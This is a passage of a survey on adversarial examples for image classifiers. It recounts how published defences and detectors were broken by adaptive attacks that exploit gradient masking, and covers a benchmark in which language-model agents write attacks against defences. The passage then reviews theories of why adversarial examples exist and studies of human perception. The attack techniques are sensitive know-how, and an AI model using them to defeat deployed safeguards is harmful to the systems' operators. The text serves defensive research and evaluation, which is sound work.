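*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose rejecting altered images instead of classifying them. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. Attacks tailored to each detector got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

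One defence retrained the network with an extra label for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attack tailored to the defence succeeded on every image, and the average ℓ2 distance it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another defence, a detector that monitored the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack tailored to this detector defeated it completely, and the changes to the images remained invisible.

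Some designers had mistaken a quirk of the data for a property of adversarial examples. One detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed them. An attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10 clean and adversarial images did not differ in this way.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempts sometimes failed. One detector switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first tailored attack, because the attack's objective was hard to optimise, so they had to reformulate it. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly good.

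### Nine defences from one conference

Nine defences presented at a major 2018 machine learning conference were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found that seven masked the gradient. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. For some of these defences, the table compares the accuracy that the designers measured under their own attacks with the accuracy under the new ones.

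| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from patches of clean ones | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generator | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

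The designers of the random resizing defence called a stronger test "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later ran such a test by averaging the gradient over the random choices.

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, replaces a digit image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version stopped some of the attacks because its search for the nearest image is imperfect.

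The two defences that did not mask the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, and neither lost any of its claimed robustness. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The pixel encoding was less accurate even when its designers added adversarial training, because they had trained it against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

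Almost no designers ran adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had made the defences more reliable. They chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most were no more robust than the undefended baseline. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

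One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, changes the model's architecture to break the gradient on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the model's scores change abruptly. With adversarial training added, the defence's reported accuracy under attack was 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over the neighbourhood of each image. The new layers had also made adversarial training less effective, because they kept the attacks used in training from finding good adversarial examples.

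Another defence adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the model's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, and the defence detected none of them.

The designers of these thirteen defences had run adaptive tests, but often by reusing an attack built for an older defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, combined differently for each one. They concluded that no fixed attack could have broken all thirteen.

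### A network that votes across resolutions and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more ambitious architectural defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Inspired partly by the eye's small movements, they give the network several versions of an image at once. For CIFAR-10, these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. Each version gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and slight changes in contrast and colour. They then enlarge the versions to the same size and stack them, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three.

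The second part of the design takes a vote among simple classifiers attached to many of the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this because they found that an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a car mainly affects the last few layers. A classifier attached to an earlier layer usually still labelled the image a dog.

One very confident layer can determine the result of an ordinary average, so the defence combines the votes with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose three voters score "cat" and "dog" as (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). The averages are 1.3 and 3.3, so "dog" wins because of one voter. CrossMax first subtracts each voter's top score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each label's highest remaining score, both zero here, and takes the median for each label. "Cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −2, so "cat" wins. When the voters are layers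 of one network, the rule takes the third-highest score instead of the median.

Without adversarial training, the best combination of three such networks scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The leading adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the new defence's scores to about 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about four points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their networks produced changes a person could interpret, such as features of the target class, and took this as a sign of robustness.

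Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and found strong signs of masking. The loss had large spikes around each image, and most disappeared when they held the randomness fixed. On the modified network with known adversarial examples, the original evaluation passed only 60% of the tests. They then attacked the defence in several stages, using 100 test images.

| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
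|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row shows how much CrossMax had masked the network's vulnerability. Adversarial examples made for a network with a plain average also fooled the network with CrossMax, although attacking CrossMax directly had often failed. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that combinations of weak detectors were not significantly harder to beat than the individual detectors.

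The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack could exceed the budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output, so the changes could grow to 160/255. Fort (2025) reported the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

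Some of the disagreement remains because Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions. Neither the models nor their training code were public. Fort attacked a stronger version within the proper budget and measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a preliminary figure that is less than half of the original 48%. Some of the successful attacks also misled people. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels agreed with the network that an altered picture of a house showed a road and an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that 8/255 can be enough to change what a person sees, though two selected pictures are weak evidence of how often this happens.

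### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

PixelDefend's successors add noise to mask the perturbation and then clean the image with a diffusion model, as some certified smoothing methods do. They omit the majority vote over noisy copies that gives smoothing its guarantee, so the only evidence that they work is their accuracy under attack.

That accuracy is hard to measure because cleaning is random and, as *NADD* (2026) notes, can take several hundred steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on such a defence. The first approximated the cleaning with a simpler network and failed, apparently because that network did not capture how much the cleaned images vary from run to run. The second succeeded by computing the gradient through the whole process. This was possible only because the defence was a weaker one with nine steps, and it still took two data-centre processors two days.

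Good scores under tests that use less computation are weak evidence of robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion cleaning, and recommends PGD averaged over the defence's randomness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes cleaning defences as particularly vulnerable once the attacker computes accurate gradients. Stronger tests also need more computation, which limits the number of test images. *NADD* uses 512, which gives a standard error of up to about two percentage points.

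*PurSAMERE* (2026) makes the cleaning deterministic, which removes one of these obstacles. It tests its defence against an attacker who knows the entire process, including the random seed, but the attack still uses an approximate gradient.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra time may matter to a designer whose opponents have little computing power, but it does not remove the adversarial examples.

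### A noise-and-filter layer near the top of the rankings

In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues described a cleaning method that takes much less computation in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. They add random noise to every pixel, then apply a filter up to 100 times that smooths the image but keeps its edges. They train the network adversarially with this layer in place. They argue on geometric grounds that the filter should shrink perturbations and the noise should move an attacked image out of a thin region where the network makes errors.

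Their largest network has 90.12% clean accuracy and 74.32% under AutoAttack, which they rank second. The same architecture without the layer, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues on three times as many synthetic images, has 93.04% and 71.41%. But standard AutoAttack does not average over randomness, and the advantage shrinks under the version that does:

| Network | Without the layer, AutoAttack | With the layer, AutoAttack | With the layer, averaged |
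|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

For the smallest network, more than half of the gain disappears. For the largest, 1.6 points remain.

Stalder and colleagues tested their layer against an adaptive attack they built themselves, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone. The layer still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual budget. They concede that gradient masking may explain part of the larger gains they saw in other tests.

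This test has three weaknesses. It covered only the two smaller networks, not the one near the top of the ranking. It used at most ten steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds against another randomised defence. Finally, Stalder and colleagues treat the filtered image without noise as the average of the layer's output. That would be correct for a linear filter, but theirs adjusts to differences between neighbouring pixels, which the noise changes, so the attack relies on an approximation whose error they did not measure. The remaining 1.6-point gain could be real, but a similar gain for MeanSparse became a small loss when outsiders attacked it.

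### Attacks written by AI agents

Each adaptive attack has needed an expert to read the paper and code and work out what to change. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. An agent receives a defence's description and code and must produce images that defeat it. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in the original researchers' code.

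The gap seems to come largely from the code, since the exercises implement real defences in a form that is easy to analyse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, with 75% and 79%, but on the original code they broke 13% and 30%. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so 37% is probably a poor guide to what agents can do now.

A success on the benchmark does not necessarily refute the published defence. In the first version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) caution that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings. A model could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving the agents the attack paper did not significantly improve their results. If agents become good at breaking defences, designers could use them to run a demanding adaptive test before publishing.

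### How much the failures prove

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. This count doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because researchers choose which ones to re-test. They may prefer defences with striking claims or suspicious designs, and a failed attempt to break a defence is less likely to lead to a paper than a successful one.

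This objection applies less to the three rounds above than to isolated attacks. Carlini and Wagner examined the first papers on detection, Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible defence at one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all the defences they had initially selected. Their results are good evidence that a defence from those years was likely to fail if it had neither adversarial training nor a proof.

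Many other defences have not been re-tested, for practical reasons. When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found 211 papers with suitably different defences and public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. A defence may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody could get its code to work.

A broken defence shows that one design was less robust than its designers claimed. Tramèr and colleagues stress that this does not show every version of the idea to be useless. It is even weaker evidence against untried architectures. But the broken designs include rounding, random transformations, sparse layers, detectors, generators and voting, and many failed for the same reason. A new architecture that uses any of these therefore needs stronger evidence than a standard benchmark score.

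Adversarial training has held up much better than many other defences, which lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. Years of better attacks have lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method by only about six points, from 50.0% in their own test to 44.04% on RobustBench. Current scores may also fall somewhat. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled new sets of attacks that match or exceed AutoAttack's overall strength on most of 13 defences, including 10 of the 13 for ℓ∞ changes. They point out that AutoAttack cannot show how far its result is from the worst case.

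## Laboratory experiments on causes, with networks and with people

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist, so most defences have been guesses about what might help. Since 2019, three explanations have led to controlled experiments, and each suggests a different remedy: removing certain faint patterns from the training data, giving the network more capacity to represent concepts separately, or shrinking the set of images it classifies as a given object, such as a cat.

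### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses anything that helps. An attacker can then change the network's output by replacing one class's patterns with another's.

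Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are examples, because each is slightly correlated with the label and the attacker can reverse the correlation.

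To find out whether real photographs have such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, add a small perturbation computed to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and label the result "cat", though any person would still call it a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

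| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the most convincing because it gives every image of a class the same wrong label. If every dog were labelled a cat, for example, a network that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network instead scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. That accuracy must come from the perturbations, so they carried information about real cats.

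One objection to the random version is that an attack may add faint traces of a cat's visible features, and a network could learn from those. Gabriel Goh's comment *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that this can happen and accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the fixed version controls for it, since the visible features there point to the wrong class.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also examined the definition of such features. The definition would include the sum of a robust, visible feature and a meaningless one, even though an attacker who exploits that sum changes only the meaningless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point about the definition, but a network trained on perturbations of that kind would learn nothing about real photographs, and their network did learn something about them.

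The explanation also accounts for attacks that carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on similar photographs should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a sixth network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

### Why training would favour a fragile pattern

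Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a two-class task with bell-curve noise, which shows how an accurate classifier comes to depend on a fragile measurement. When the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A measurement with a small mean therefore gets a large weight if its variance is small enough.

Suppose a visible measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a variance of 1, and a faint one averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. The classifier then gives them weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%.

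In their formula, adversarial training acts as if every measurement had some extra variance. This barely changes the weight of the visible measurement but greatly reduces the weight of the faint one. At one strength of training, both weights are about 0.84 to 0.85, and accuracy is 86% on clean inputs and 79% under the same attack. Clean accuracy is 12 points lower than before because the classifier no longer relies much on the faint measurement, which is its best evidence.

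### Removing the patterns from the data

If these patterns are the cause, ordinary training on photographs without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's last inner layer responded to it as it did to the training image. The new picture contained, roughly, only what that network uses.

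An ordinary network trained on pictures made with a robust network had good accuracy on the original test images and was much more robust than usual. A network trained on pictures made with an ordinary network was also accurate but had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that the training data affect robustness. The method still requires adversarial training, which produces the robust network used to make the pictures.

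Other adversarial examples exploit faults in one particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, credit the commenters with replicating and extending the original results. Ilyas and colleagues agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but claim that the useful patterns alone are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless training discourages it from using them. Nakkiran's examples suggest that removing those patterns would still leave some adversarial examples.

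### Concepts that share dimensions

The second explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers often model a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

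The drawback is interference, meaning that each active feature also slightly activates those it overlaps with. Suppose the feature "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 80 others, and a "wheel" signal below 0.3 has no effect. An ordinary image might activate three of those others at a strength of 0.5, which produces a false signal of only 0.15. An attacker who raises all 80 by just 0.05 produces a false signal of 0.4, which is above the threshold. The attacker's whole change has a length of 0.45, less than that of activating a single feature at 0.5. Many small aligned changes add up here as before, but inside the network.

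Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of inputs into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. They controlled superposition, in which features share dimensions, by changing how often each input is zero, because rarely active features can share dimensions with less interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Arora et al. (2026), reports that the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

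Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 such networks with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units, and measured superposition as the number of features per dimension. In a replication of the earlier attack, this number had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

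Even in these small networks, vulnerability depended on more than the number of features. It dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

### A task where the cause can be switched off

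In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they could compute the right answer after any perturbation. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right label is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this information through an m-dimensional layer. If m is smaller than the number of classes, the class directions must overlap.

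They worked out the best attack for this network. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each piece of evidence in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$$

where w_i is the direction of the class that the evidence supports. With directions at right angles, this is zero for every class except j and k. With overlapping directions, evidence for unrelated classes becomes useful to the attacker as well. The perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores about 0.

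When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. So in this task, superposition causes adversarial examples, and removing it eliminates them.

The same experiment explains when attacks on one network also work on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

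### Superposition in image networks

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted a perturbation's side effects on classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the network with the ten-dimensional layer, even though that layer had room for all ten classes. More room in the last layer therefore doesn't remove adversarial examples from a real network, though earlier layers may still be crowded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they haven't shown that it is necessary.

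They also found that weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small, can have the same effect as a narrow layer. Increasing it reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in an image network, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They took ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained at several strengths and fitted each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few patterns in a large dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Arora et al. point out that nobody has tested the alternatives. For example, a robust network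 might have less varied activity, which would be easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap.

They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This increase is consistent with an attack that works through interference, which should activate many features at once. But images attacked with the one-step method activated only 128.

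Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained results that conflict with the simple version of the theory. They also fitted sparse autoencoders, but used them to count features directly, giving little weight to features that are rarely active:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as 4, but four features count as about 1.2 if one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each.

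Adversarial training did not always lower this count, which suggests that robustness does not require less superposition. It as much as doubled the count in networks trained to tell two classes apart, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers, though this rise disappeared in a much narrower version of the network. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

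The feature count depends on how well the autoencoder works, and more features do not necessarily mean more harmful overlaps. But if superposition can increase with adversarial training, it is hard to argue that the training works mainly by reducing superposition.

### Joining the two explanations

Adversarial training may reduce superposition only as a side effect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of small network with 100 inputs, but made 30 of them strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak inputs at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training discards non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, which leaves the remaining features less crowded.

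However, the experiment makes this outcome very likely. A weak input is never larger than 0.2, while the attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 or more. The attacker can therefore overwrite any weak input, so the network gains nothing by storing it. Elimadi also cautions that rebuilding a list of numbers is much simpler than classifying photographs.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If superposition is the main cause, a wide enough network could keep all its features without the interference, but if non-robust features are the cause, a wider network would just have more room for them. Larger networks have improved benchmark results only modestly, and always in combination with adversarial training. The decisive experiment would be to reduce superposition in an image network by some means other than widening it, and then attack the network.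 Bereska and colleagues propose reducing superposition through the architecture, for example with activation functions designed to discourage overlap.

### How large the set of "cat" images is

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If the "cat" manifold extends in almost every direction, any image of a dog will have a "cat" input nearby. Unlike the concentration theorems, which are about the shape of the data, this explanation is about the shape of the regions a network creates, which training can change.

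To sample the set, they begin with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that it shows a cat. After collecting up to a million such images, they measure how many dimensions the images vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

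| Images of one class | Dimensions available | Participation ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. The problem also occurs in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions rather than fixed labels. Its set for "a photo of a bedroom" has more than 135,000 dimensions, and so does its set for a string of random letters.

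If the explanation is right, networks with smaller sets should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that as robust accuracy rises, the sets have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random image. Samples from most of the networks look like noise to a person, but in one of the most robust networks, the classes with the fewest dimensions produced recognisable animals, including a deer from a set with a participation ratio of 80.

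These comparisons show a correlation. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have smaller sets, and the more robust ones also differ in training data, size and method. Adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues demonstrate a causal effect only in a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

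$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\Big(\max\big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\big\}\Big)^2$$

where R is the typical length of the ellipsoid's axes. Each missing dimension adds one sixth to the squared distance. For CIFAR-10, it falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

The direction of the effect is clear, but the effect is too small to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image only 1.74.

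Their method of measuring the sets also has a problem. Every sample starts as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network classify it as "cat", the samples remain almost pure noise, and the participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the true shape of the set. The measured dimension then partly reflects how easily the network's output changes, so some of its correlation with robustness comes from the method itself. The figure of 10 for natural images is probably too low as an estimate for people, because it covers only photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings and very grainy pictures.

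The proposed remedy is still specific enough to test. Researchers could train a network without adversarial examples, using a penalty on the dimension of these sets, and see whether it resists attacks.

### Whether people are a proof that robustness is possible

People are the usual evidence that a robust classifier can exist, since the perturbations that fool networks rarely fool them. But the comparison favors people, because an attacker can compute perturbations from a network's weights and nobody has the weights of a human brain. People have mostly been tested on perturbations designed to fool networks, and a network can also do well against perturbations designed for a different target. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost hardly any accuracy to perturbations computed on a normally trained one.

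Several experiments have tested whether adversarial perturbations also affect people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled many networks at once, then showed people the perturbed images for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations influenced which of two labels people chose. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people which of two altered copies of a photograph looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

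A forced choice between two pictures can reveal a very slight bias, and the same people would presumably still have named the object correctly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes another experiment, in which participants picked the label a computer was most likely to give an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images. The perturbations evidently mean something to people, even if they seldom change what people see.

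Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo reported in 2023 that small perturbations computed on ordinary networks left people's answers almost unchanged, while perturbations of similar size computed on adversarially trained networks often changed them and could steer them towards a chosen category. Human vision is therefore also sensitive to certain small changes in an image, and adversarially trained networks model it well enough to find some of them.

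In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues ran the experiment that came closest to a direct attack on a brain. They searched for small changes to an image that would alter the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys, and found that these neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. An animal's judgement combines many neurons and could be much more stable than any one of them, but the result still weakens the assumption that copying the brain's internal responses would make a network robust.

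A broad comparison gives little support to that assumption either. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to the brain activity or behaviour of primates. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour at most 6%. Some individual tests, particularly of how a model responds to texture, were better predictors. The attack budgets were at most 1/255, compared with the usual 4/255.

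They also had to leave out seven models whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, because these models interfere with the gradient and AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier reports that this design improves robustness may therefore overstate the improvement.

Training on human judgements may be more promising than imitating neurons. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues found that larger perturbations are needed to fool networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that as accuracy rises, these perturbations fall less on the parts of the image that people rely on. Harmonization, which trains networks to use those parts, increased the size of the perturbations needed and shifted them towards those parts without lowering accuracy. Adversarial training had both effects but lowered accuracy.

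### Where robust networks and people disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks divide images into categories as people do. Using four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, they searched for pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched the outputs of an image generator without using the networks' gradients, so gradient masking could not affect the search. Every picture contained something that looked like an object.

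They made 1,008 pictures covering all six pairs of networks. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures by choosing between the two labels, so each picture was judged by ten people.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| A person and the majority of the other nine | 85.0–86.8% |
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A person and one of 17 other robust networks | 67.3% |
| A person and a network the picture was made to target | 48.6–51.3% |

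The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two targeted networks always give opposite answers. Each answer a participant gives matches exactly one of them, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network was closer to people than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, agreement with that network reached 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four networks stood out in this way with real participants, even on pictures where all ten agreed.

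The 17 other networks are a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the pictures. These networks agreed with people more often than chance, but 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the researchers searched for pictures on which robust networks disagree, and nobody can search in the same way for pictures on which people disagree.

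These pictures are not small changes to photographs, so the disagreements do not count as failures of robustness within a budget. Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, and these pictures can be far from any of them. A network could therefore resist every small perturbation of every photograph and still classify a picture as a race car when nearly everyone sees a lion. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack matched people's judgments no better. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the images of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers have matched people better on small images, but nobody has yet tested them on pictures like these.

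## Go programs and language models

A budget such as 8/255 makes sense for images because a small change to every pixel does not change what the picture shows. Go positions and sentences have no equivalent, since one extra stone can decide a game and the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Simple attacks on Go programs and language models are usually simple in the sense that a person can describe them briefly or carry them out by hand.

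### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

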